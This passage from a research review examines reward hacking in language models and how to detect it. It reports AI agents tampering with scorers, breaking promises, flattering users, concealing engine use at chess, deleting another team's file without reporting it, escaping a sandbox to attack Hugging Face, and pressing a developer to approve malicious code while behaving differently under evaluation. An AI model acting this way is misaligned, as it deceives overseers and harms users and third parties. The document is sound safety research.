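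| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The ratios in the last column correspond to Δ values of about 0.7 and 4.2. The later version broke its promise nearly as often before it had read any documents, so the 87% does not mean that it learned to lie from the documents. The belief that the grader rewards honesty had the larger effect, making the model keep its word. Its honesty seems to have depended heavily on what it thought would be rewarded.

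Training that specifically encourages hacking had a similar effect, which is the most direct link in these experiments between reward hacking and reward seeking. A version of GPT-OSS 120B trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

Siding with the grader shows that a model's beliefs about the grader affect what it does, but not why. A model might value approval for its own sake or seek it to protect some other goal, and Højmark and colleagues do not try to distinguish these motives. It might even treat the grader as the best available guide to what the task requires, which would be reasonable when the choice is between two kinds of quotation mark, but less so when the model breaks an explicit promise.

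The result also concerns only programming tasks, and the researchers could not rule out that some unnoticed feature of the documents favoured the grader. The versions of o3 they tested had no safety training, so their behaviour may differ from that of the released model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, using published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The effect did not appear. This was a small course project, and Olmo's training may have been too different from o3's to produce the same effect, but the result is a reason not to assume that all such training creates reward-seekers.

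### Which habits training favours

A theory of reward-seeking should explain when reinforcement learning produces it. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for describing the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. *Physics of RL* proposes, based on a mathematical toy model, that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

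A small example, not taken from either work, shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose a model starts by failing about 90% of the time in every environment. About 10% of the time it uses a trick that works only in that environment, and once in 10,000 attempts it works out what the grader checks and delivers that. Both the trick and the reasoning about the grader earn a reward of 1, and failure earns 0. One unit of training multiplies the odds of a rewarded approach, relative to failure, by $e$, or about 2.7.

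The developers have ten units to divide equally among the environments. Training on a local trick helps only in its own environment. Training on reasoning about the grader helps everywhere, so that approach always gets the benefit of all ten units. Exponential tilting then gives these shares of the model's attempts:

| Environments | Units of training in each | Local trick | Reasoning about the grader |
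|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 5 | 83% | 12% |
| 5 | 2 | 19% | 57% |
| 10 | 1 | 8% | 65% |

A trick that works in only one environment keeps its thousandfold initial advantage over reward-seeking if the model trains only in that environment, but with ten environments no single trick is reinforced often enough to compete. The toy model in *Physics of RL* gives a similar result, in which reward-seeking can start out much rarer and still dominate if training is varied enough.

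The example depends on two strong assumptions, that reasoning about the grader transfers perfectly and that tricks do not transfer at all. The arithmetic is also not specific to reward-seeking. A habit of working out what the user wants would transfer too, and it would grow just as fast wherever the grader rewards what users want. That habit probably starts out much more common than reward-seeking. Reward-seeking gains an advantage only in environments where the grader rewards something other than what the user wants, so the number of flawed graders matters as well as the variety of tasks. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly argues that reward-seeking is one of a family of motives that training could favour equally.

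For the ideal policy, the covariance between a trait and the reward determines whether the trait grows. A neural network behaves less simply, because it cannot change the probability of one answer without changing others. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) derives how this affects a trait's growth at the start of training. The covariance can be split into parts, each for a different direction in which the network's parameters can move. The trait's initial growth is the sum of these parts, each weighted by how strongly movement in that direction changes the outputs.

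Suppose the covariance between length and reward is +0.02 in a direction with weight 50 and −0.05 in directions with weight 1. The total is −0.03, so longer answers score slightly worse. But the initial growth in length is 50 × 0.02 − 0.05 = 0.95, so answers get longer. These weights are realistic, since the leading weight in the paper was 10 to 100 times as large as most of the others. In several of the paper's experiments, the analysis predicted longer answers even though length and reward had a negative covariance.

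A trait can grow without earning any reward if the network's representation of it overlaps with that of something that is rewarded. Rewarding hacking could therefore make a model more malicious if the network represents hacking and malice in overlapping ways, which depends on what it learned earlier.

### A persona, a habit or an artefact

Golechha and colleagues suspect that a model sometimes goes from having done bad things to being a bad model, because training strengthens a character who cheats, and that character also lies and schemes. This persona account is the best explanation of the dictatorship fantasies in *School of Reward Hacks*, since no plausible grader would reward them. It could also explain why open models showed weaker effects, if they associate hacking less strongly with wrongdoing or have a less definite character to corrupt. The researchers offer both explanations for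 the weaker effects as hypotheses and tested neither. The persona account also implies that giving a model permission to hack should weaken the spread, but their trial of this method, known as inoculation prompting, gave unclear results.

A general habit of seeking reward fits other findings better. It explains why models trained to hack chose ignorant graders, and why one trained to cheat on tests followed its grader's preferences in programming style. It is also consistent with the institute's experiments, in which telling a hacking Olmo model that it was under evaluation reduced its misbehaviour more than telling it to act ethically did. But the samples were small, and a model with a bad persona might also behave better under observation.

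Some of the effect may come from the material used to teach the hacks. In the institute's experiments, training on the documents alone made Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B more misaligned before any reinforcement learning. Measuring the increase in misalignment from the original model would therefore wrongly attribute this part of it to hacking. In *School of Reward Hacks*, the control data rule out fine-tuning in general as the cause, but a model that imitates a thousand lazy answers may learn to act like a bad assistant whether or not it understands that the answers exploit a measure.

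Some misalignment still appeared in the prompted version, which does not use the documents, so the documents cannot be the whole explanation. But that version also has a flaw, because its instructions asked the model not to hack and training then rewarded it for hacking. The model was therefore learning to disobey as well as to cheat, and disobedience might spread more readily than an exploit that nobody had forbidden.

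The evidence is fairly good that reward hacking spreads to other kinds of reward hacking and makes some models more responsive to graders. The evidence that it produces hostility or sabotage is weaker, because those effects vary with the model, the test and even the random seed. The explanations are compatible, since a varied set of hacks could both teach a model to look for the grader and strengthen an unpleasant character.

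### From tests to learned preferences

These results may not carry over to preference training, because the institute's models were trained against automatic tests, the central o3 results concern an automatic grader, and *School of Reward Hacks* used no reward. Exponential tilting works the same way for any reward, so a habit that raises reward across many tasks should also become more common when the reward comes from a reward model, though it is less certain what that habit would be.

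Cheating on a test is usually easy to distinguish from an honest attempt, as when a program exits before the tests run, and a model has read plenty of text that describes such tricks as cheating. A persuasive wrong answer is harder to distinguish from an honest mistake, and the model may have no internal signal that it is doing anything wrong. If hacking spreads because a model connects it with wrongdoing, it should spread less when the model does not represent its errors as errors. The shop assistants are a more worrying case because they claimed features that their own prompts ruled out.

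In *School of Reward Hacks*, however, training on coding hacks alone did not cause emergent misalignment, while training on a mixture that included emails and poems did. Padding an email with polite phrases is much closer to how policies exploit a reward model than rewriting a test report is. Taylor and colleagues note that developers will keep using human feedback for tasks that no program can check, so the result for coding hacks is only limited reassurance. Still, the users in their experiment stated exactly how they would judge each answer, whereas a policy in ordinary RLHF has to infer what scores well from its rewards and may learn a hack without representing a grader.

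The most direct evidence comes from Williams and colleagues, who trained models on simulated users' ratings. The models' scores on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy often barely changed. This suggests that the harmful behaviour stayed mostly within situations like those in which it was rewarded, although standard question sets may be poor at detecting the kind of misbehaviour that the institute found mainly when models had to act. A better test would be to train one policy against a reward model fitted to human comparisons, train a second in the same way but with the reward model's known errors corrected, and run both through the monitoring and framing scenarios.

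## What released models show

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update four days later because the updated model flattered users. This is the clearest public case in which a preference signal appears to have changed a released assistant's behaviour. OpenAI explained it briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and more fully in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025). Most other evidence about released models comes from tests of agents on software tasks, where nobody outside the developers knows which rewards shaped the behaviour.

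### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its chat models on several rewards at once, covering whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory, and brought in fresher data. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

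Testing changes separately can miss this. Suppose the combined reward for an honest answer is 0.2 higher than for a flattering one, and each of three changes cuts that lead by 0.1. The honest answer stays ahead after any one change, so separate tests would show no problem, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.1. At β = 0.1, exponential tilting multiplies the odds of the honest answer over the flattering one by about 7.4 before the changes. After all three, it instead multiplies the odds of the flattering answer over the honest one by about 2.7.

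Besides flattering users, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, some for deeply personal advice. Neither of OpenAI's accounts includes an estimate of how many people the update affected badly.

Several checks before the launch failed to stop it:

- **Automatic tests** of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy.
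- **Expert testers** spent time talking to the model. Some said that it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy.
- **A trial with a small number of users** went well. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The last check, a trial with users, could hardly have caught the problem because it relied on the same kind of judgement as the new reward. A larger trial would not have helped, for the same reason. Testers were uneasy about the model, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval.

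A sycophancy test might not have been enough either, because such tests often missed harmful behavior in the models that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' feedback. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understood all the ways it could go wrong.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

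The company then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality block a launch even when user trials looked good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase and said it would give long-term satisfaction more weight when collecting feedback. That last change resembles the delayed ratings in the *RLHS* shop experiment, and likewise helps only if users learn the outcome.

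Outside testers now measure sycophancy in new models too. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a commercial AI safety firm, gives Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, from November 2026, a sycophancy score of 17.0%. The same model scored 30.7% on a test for dark patterns, which are manipulative ways of steering users. Such scores help compare models on one set of prompts, but they don't measure how the flattery affects users.

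### Agents that take shortcuts

Cheating by software agents is easier to check for than flattery. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how, by June 2025, models from several developers were raising their scores by modifying tests or scoring code. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, had designed its tasks to be robust to cheating.

Gray Swan's tracker tests for the same tendency on ordinary tasks, using a method described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Each agent goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and the testers run each variant five times. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, the agent has to free space in a build cache, a store of files that several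 software teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
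| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Each figure is the average of the rates in the 25 scenarios, so an agent that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. Opus 5.5's 4.1% could therefore come from cheating consistently in one scenario or occasionally in many, a difference that would matter to a company choosing a model. The estimates are also imprecise because there are so few scenarios. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which is too wide to distinguish it from several models with similar scores, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

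Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them. It pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

The term "reward hacking" applies more loosely here than in the training experiments. An agent that tampers with a scorer is clearly raising a proxy score. An agent that deletes another team's file to free space meets its stated goal at the expense of what the teams wanted, but the scenario doesn't show whether training ever rewarded similar behavior. The agent may have misjudged who needed the file.

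The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found models cheating in its tests of hacking ability, which require a model to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated network. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes attempts to search the internet for the solution, attack systems outside the task and probe the testing software for the answer. All of the models tested, five according to Constantin (2026) in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, tried to cheat some of the time. AISI used an AI monitor to find the attempts, and it treats the measured rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some.

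One of those tasks was impossible because of a configuration mistake. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing infrastructure. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

When the researchers asked models afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited, the models did not reliably admit it, and they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. By contrast, Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72% of reward-hacking episodes, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The results may differ because the studies used different models and tasks, and AISI mentions one model that often wrote no reasoning for the action in question.

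Reward hacking during a test can affect people who have nothing to do with the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, escaped from their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer.

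### How wording changes the rate

Chess has become a standard test for cheating because a strong chess program will beat any language model that plays fairly. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a 2025 Palisade Research experiment in which models had to beat the chess engine Stockfish. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game's environment in 88% of runs and never won normally. The earlier o1-preview attempted hacks in 36% of its 123 runs.

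In November 2026 a similar test led to a dispute about what such rates mean. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment by Dean Valentine with a version of OpenAI's Astra that predates GPT-6.2. According to the prompt, the model was "being evaluated on your ability to play chess" and only a win would score. The model's environment included a chess engine, and the prompt did not prohibit using it. Astra used the engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never disclosed using it in its final output.

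Hoang then asked what "your ability" means to a model trained to use tools. A person's chess ability does not include a computer, but a tool-using model might reasonably count whatever is in its environment. So Hoang linked the phrase to a short definition explaining that an assessment of your own ability concerns what you can work out from your own knowledge and reasoning. The definition did not mention engines or prohibit any tool.

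| Wording | Games in which Astra used the engine |
|---|---|
| "Your ability", with no definition | 20 of 20 |
| "Your own ability", with the full definition | 0 of 5 |
| "Your own reasoning" in place of "your ability" | 1 of 10 |
| "Your own ability", defined only as "Your own knowledge" | 3 of 10 |

Five games are too few to establish that the true rate is zero. If Astra still used the engine 45% of the time, there would be about a one in 20 chance of five games without it. The two "own" wordings tested ten times each were also among the five most promising of the 41 Hoang had tried, although those ten games were new for each wording. But luck is not a plausible explanation for a drop from 20 out of 20 games to none out of five.

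Hoang concludes that failing to infer an unstated rule is different from knowingly breaking one, and that the original test can't distinguish the two. The results of the five games support this. Astra lost all of them, and a loss scored zero, so a model aiming only for the stated score would have had reason to keep using the engine, unless it expected the evaluator to disqualify the win. The ambiguity doesn't excuse Astra's failure to disclose that it used the engine. Someone who read only its final output in the first 20 games would have badly misjudged how well it plays chess.

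Brendan Long objected in a comment that finding the right wording after the fact is little help. Hoang could try 41 prompts and see which one worked, but an ordinary user has to know in advance that the model will do what was intended. This objection seems right about safety and is compatible with Hoang's point about intent. The rate of 20 out of 20 is a fair measure of how often this model departs from what the tester wanted under that prompt, but a poor measure of how often it breaks a rule it understands.

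Explicitly prohibiting cheating does not always stop it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 attempts. With no instruction about cheating, models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% legitimately. The strictest prompt listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than before. Cheating also shifted from searching for published solutions towards probing the test infrastructure. Misunderstanding might explain much of the original 33%, but it is an unlikely explanation for cheating that continued after the prompt listed what was forbidden.

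### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. A model may mention its suspicion in its reasoning, or the suspicion may appear only in its internal activations. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer models can often recognise tests, and that unrealistic data or tool responses can reveal them.

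This matters for low rates in particular. Let $a$ be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, and let its rate of cheating be $p_1$ in those runs and $p_2$ in the others. Then

$$\text{measured rate} = a\,p_1 + (1-a)\,p_2$$

Suppose a model recognises 96% of tests and never cheats in those, but cheats 20% of the time otherwise. Its measured cheating rate would be 20% of the remaining 4%, or 0.8%. In real use, where there is no test to recognise, it would cheat in 20% of its tasks. A model that cheated 0.8% of the time everywhere would have the same score.

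The example's 96% comes from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), which reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model can consider this possibility without believing it, and believing it need not change what the model does. The example assumes the worst case, in which recognizing an evaluation stops all cheating. AISI's figure also concerns a different model and different tests from Gray Swan's, so it is not a reason to multiply Astra's score by 25.

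The important question, then, is how much awareness of being tested changes behaviour, and there is little published evidence on it. The closest is in the system card for Mythos 5.2, the testing report Anthropic published with the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed transcripts from an automatic audit, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readouts connected awareness of the test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But, as cheema complains, the card gives little or no estimate of how large the changes in behaviour were, or even whether they were for the better.

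These figures still allow a rough bound on how much awareness explains in one comparison. On Gray Swan's test, cheating fell from 14.1% for Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5. If awareness shaped the models' choices as often there as in Anthropic's audit, and neither model cheated when awareness shaped its choices, then Opus 5 cheated in about 21% of its remaining runs. If Opus 5.5 had cheated at the same rate in its own remaining runs, its overall rate would have been about 13%, not 4.1%. On these assumptions, the increase in awareness explains less than one point of the ten-point fall. The assumptions are strong, since models may recognise one kind of test much more easily than another, but they suggest that something besides awareness improved.

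Awareness can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026 AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking task with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

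In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the task in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were part of the test, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers not to dismiss bad behaviour by a model that thinks nothing is real. The incident supports this advice, because the developer was real, contrary to what the model believed.

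Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training improved them or they had become better at noticing the evaluation. The distinction matters most if a model seeks reward, because its good behavior in a test then depends on what it expects the grader to want. This seemed to be true of o3 in the promise experiment.

### Which reward was responsible?

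Even a perfectly accurate measurement of how often a released model cheats or flatters would not identify the reward that produced the behaviour. For the ideal policy, the covariance that drives a trait's growth is a weighted sum of the trait's covariances with the separate rewards, so different combinations of rewards can produce the same behaviour but require different remedies. Suppose flattery becomes more common and the sum is +0.08. Users' ratings might contribute +0.10 and a correctness check −0.02, or an AI grader that scores warm phrasing highly might contribute the full +0.08.

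A released model's habit may come from something other than a reward. OpenAI fine-tunes its models on answers written by people or by existing models before it applies any reward, so a model can pick up a habit from those examples. The system prompt can also change behaviour, as OpenAI's Sunday-night correction did without retraining. User memory may also contribute. OpenAI has seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence of a broad effect.

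A developer could separate these influences by retraining the model without one of the rewards, or by checking whether each reward scores flattering answers above honest ones. Outsiders can do neither, because they lack access to the rewards and to the versions of the model saved during training. They can compare models, but models differ in many ways at once. AISI found that cheating did not clearly rise or fall with capability among the five models it tested, and inferred that cheating depends heavily on training techniques. The inference is reasonable, but the sample is small and the result does not identify which techniques matter.

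The GPT-4o case is unusually informative because OpenAI knew what it had changed and the behaviour appeared within days, but the cause is still uncertain. OpenAI first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In its longer account, it blamed several changes and described user feedback only as a likely amplifier. Withdrawing the update reversed all the changes together, so the recovery doesn't show which of them mattered. Neither account mentions a version retrained without the thumbs-up reward, which would show whether that reward mattered.

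For the agents in Gray Swan's test, there isn't even a list of changes to start from. An agent may have deleted the file because training rewarded finishing tasks, because the grader never checked for side effects, or because the agent was careless about who owned what. Developers could look for the first two causes during training, when they can see the reward and the behaviour together.

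## Detecting and preventing reward hacking during training

During training, developers can see each answer and its reward, so they can look for hacking as it appears and change what the model learns from it. Some detectors examine the internals of a reward model trained on preferences. Most experiments on prevention use automatic tests, partly because they make it easier to check afterwards which answers were hacks.

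### Answers unlike the starting model's

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, in its October 2025 version, describes a reward model called InfoRM that has to squeeze what it knows about an answer into a compressed internal code. Training favours codes that predict which answer people preferred and penalises any other information about the text. The objective is

$$I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S \mid Y)$$

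Here $X$ is the pair of answers, $S$ is the code, $Y$ is the preference, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. This β sets how strongly training compresses the code and is unrelated to the KL penalty on the policy. Training penalizes the model for keeping a detail such as the number of emojis, so the model should drop it unless it helps to predict people's choices.

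InfoRM's compression removes details unrelated to the labels, but it can't separate a bias that runs through the labels from a real preference. If the answers people prefer tend to be longer, length helps predict their choices, so compression can preserve it. The measured gains are modest. On new comparisons similar to its training data, an InfoRM built on Llama2-7B was no more accurate than a standard reward model. On the less familiar comparisons in RewardBench, it was right 68.7% of the time, compared with 64.9% for the standard model.

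The code turned out to be more useful for detection. The researchers asked GPT-4 to label hacked answers and found that their codes lay far from those of the starting model's answers. They measured this with the Mahalanobis distance:

$$D_M(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)}$$

Here $s$ is the code of the new answer, μ is the average code of the starting model's answers, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together.

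Suppose the code had only two coordinates, length and amount of detail, both measured in standard deviations from the average, with a correlation of 0.8. One answer is 1.5 above average on both. Another is 1.5 above average in length but 1.5 below in detail. Both are 2.1 units from the average in a straight line, but the Mahalanobis distance is 1.6 for the first and 4.7 for the second, because long answers are usually detailed and a long answer with little detail is unusual.

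If the codes follow a normal distribution, a chi-squared test converts the distance to the probability that an ordinary answer would lie at least that far out. In two dimensions this is $e^{-D_M^2/2}$, or about 29% for the first answer and one in 77,000 for the second. The researchers flag an answer when the probability is below 1%, track the share of flagged answers during training, and treat a sharp rise as a signal to stop. They also tried subtracting a multiple of the distance from each answer's reward to penalize unusual answers.

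The team tested InfoRM on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They had no gold reward model, so GPT-4 compared the answers. Policies trained against a standard reward model got worse late in training. With InfoRM, this decline disappeared on prompts about helpfulness and was smaller on prompts about harmlessness, where the distance penalty reduced it further. For Llama2-7B, GPT-4 preferred the distance penalty to a KL penalty in 57% of helpfulness comparisons and the KL penalty in 13%. On harmlessness, the figures were 30% and 24%.

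GPT-4 identified hacks using a list of known patterns, such as excessive caution, repetition and answers that miss the point, so the evidence that hacks are outliers applies only to those patterns. Outlier detection might miss a persuasive wrong answer that looks much like the starting model's good answers, and it might flag an answer that is better than any the starting model wrote.

### An auditor with an opponent

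In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a detector against a language model, the Hacker, that learns to earn high scores from a fixed reward model while avoiding detection. The detector, a small network called the Auditor, reads the reward model's last internal layer and estimates the probability that an answer is genuinely good. The Auditor trains on new exploits as the Hacker finds them.

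A high-scoring answer from the Hacker may simply be good, so the researchers need a way to choose examples of exploits. For each prompt, they define the direction of improvement as the step from the rejected answer to the preferred one in the reward model's internal representation. They count the Hacker's answer as an exploit if it scores higher than the preferred answer but lies in a different direction.

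The researchers then freeze the Auditor and train an ordinary policy on an adjusted reward:

$$r_{\text{gated}} = r \times A^{\gamma}$$

$A$ is the Auditor's probability and γ controls the severity. In a test on 500 good answers and 500 exploits, the reward model scored the two groups almost equally, averaging 0.91 for good answers and 0.89 for exploits. The Auditor's averages were 0.89 and 0.21. At γ = 2, a good answer with average scores for its group would receive a reward of 0.72, and an average exploit would receive 0.04. The formula only works with positive scores, since multiplying a negative score by a small number would raise it.

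The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B in separate experiments on sycophancy and programming.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Programs that game the tests | Problems solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Ensemble of reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
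| InfoRM | 43.7% | 65.2 | 36.1% | 36.0% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The Auditor removed nearly all the sycophancy that PPO had added and kept nearly all the helpfulness. InfoRM was less helpful than the KL penalty in these tests, but in its developers' tests, which GPT-4 judged, it beat a KL penalty by a wide margin on helpfulness prompts. The two teams measured helpfulness differently. Each also found its own method best, and researchers rarely tune rival methods as much as their own, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence than either team's results.

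An Auditor trained on sycophancy detected length exploits fairly well, and vice versa, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer between either of these and programming was close to chance, at 0.55 to 0.62, so an Auditor may miss a new kind of exploit. Beigi and colleagues also acknowledge that it may not catch failures that come from the preference data itself. If annotators chose persuasive wrong answers, the reward model represents such answers as improvements. The Auditor therefore addresses the prediction gap but mostly not the judgement gap.

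### Exploits written out in a prompt

InfoRM and the Auditor produce numbers, so a developer still has to work out what a suspicious answer exploits. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) get a plain-language description of the exploit by optimising a prompt instead of a model's weights. They use GEPA, in which one language model attempts tasks under a system prompt, and a second, more capable model reads the attempts and their scores and rewrites the prompt. GEPA keeps rewrites that raise the score. The first model's weights never change, so any improvement must come from the prompt's text.

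They built three settings in which hacking pays:

- **Hinted questions.** Half of the multiple-choice questions contain a hint that points to a wrong answer, and on those questions only the hinted answer earns the reward.
- **Targeted sycophancy.** The model earns reward for agreeing with a delusional idea, but only when the user trusts AI. Williams and colleagues' simulated users inspired this setting.
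- **Word chains.** The model links words through common phrases and lists possible flaws in its own solution. An AI grader reads the list, so admitting a flaw can lower the score.

When a model hacked often, an AI judge found the hack stated more consistently in the optimised prompt than in the written reasoning of models trained on the same rewards by reinforcement learning. The prompts usually described the hack in detail, while the reasoning mentioned it only in passing, if at all. Biddulph and Carroll then had a language model delete the instructions that encouraged hacking, which reduced hacking and raised the true reward without any retraining.

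The comparison somewhat favours prompts, because the researchers chose hacks that a model can carry out without reasoning. In most runs, they also told the rewriting model to look for hacks, though prompts still seemed easier to monitor without that instruction. The model that cleaned the prompts was also told which hack to remove. Even so, prompt optimisation looks useful for finding loopholes before the main training run, since reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many attempts to converge.

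### What each measure can and cannot catch

The table compares these detectors with the main preventive measures.

| Measure | What it needs | What it catches or limits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoRM's outlier test | Comparisons and a sample of the starting model's answers | Answers unlike the starting model's | Persuasive errors that resemble ordinary answers |
| Auditor | The internals of a fixed reward model | High-scoring answers similar to the Hacker's exploits | Unfamiliar exploits and mistakes in the preference data |
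| Prompt optimisation | A second capable model and scored attempts | Exploits that instructions can express | Exploits that only training the weights would find |
| KL penalty | The starting model | Large shifts in behaviour, good or bad | Harmful changes that need little divergence |
| Ensemble | Several reward models | Answers on which they disagree | Errors they share |
| Updating the reward model during training | The policy's internal activations | Drift away from the reward model's training data | Wrong rankings by the reward model itself |
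| Penalising flagged answers or leaving them out | A monitor | Hacks the monitor flags | Hacks it doesn't flag |
| Inoculation prompting | A prompt that brings out the hack | Hacks that the prompt covers | Hacks that the prompt doesn't bring out |
| Confining flagged updates to removable parameters | A monitor that flags some of the hacks | Flagged hacks and related ones | Hacks the model learns separately from the flagged ones |

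### Ensembles and other forms of pessimism

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained separately for the same task. Suppose three of them score a plain answer 0.8, 0.75 and 0.7, and a strange one 1.4, 1.2 and 0.1. Averaging the scores ranks the strange answer higher, 0.9 to 0.75, while taking the lowest score ranks the plain one higher, 0.7 to 0.1. Taking the lowest score is a form of pessimism, which in reinforcement learning means assuming the worst where evidence is limited. A milder version subtracts from the average an amount that grows with the models' disagreement.

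Ensembles of reward models help, but not enough to rely on. In Beigi and colleagues' tests, averaging several reward models cut sycophancy from 67.6% to 49.8%, but helpfulness fell by 12 points. In the InfoRM comparisons on Llama2-7B, GPT-4 preferred InfoRM's answers on helpfulness by 44% to 18% over those of an ensemble that used the lowest score. The main weakness of an ensemble is that its members usually learn from the same comparisons. If most annotators preferred confident errors, all the members will too, and their agreement will look like evidence that those answers are good.

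A KL penalty discourages any output the starting model would be unlikely to produce, whether good or bad, and how much this hurts performance depends on the task. On helpfulness prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, InfoRM beat a standard reward model with a KL penalty by 64% to 10% for Llama2-7B. On harmlessness prompts, the KL penalty did about as well as InfoRM, and for Qwen2.5-7B it won by 38% to 30%, possibly because the starting model already handled many harmful requests acceptably and staying close to it was only a small disadvantage.

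Developers can instead update the reward model as the policy changes. Huang and colleagues feed the policy's internal activations into the reward model and retrain a small part of it at every step. This raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat answers, by 5 to 8 points. The method requires no new human labels, because the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt serve as the preferred and rejected ones. But if the reward model already ranks a hack first, the update reinforces that ranking.

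### Does caution backfire?

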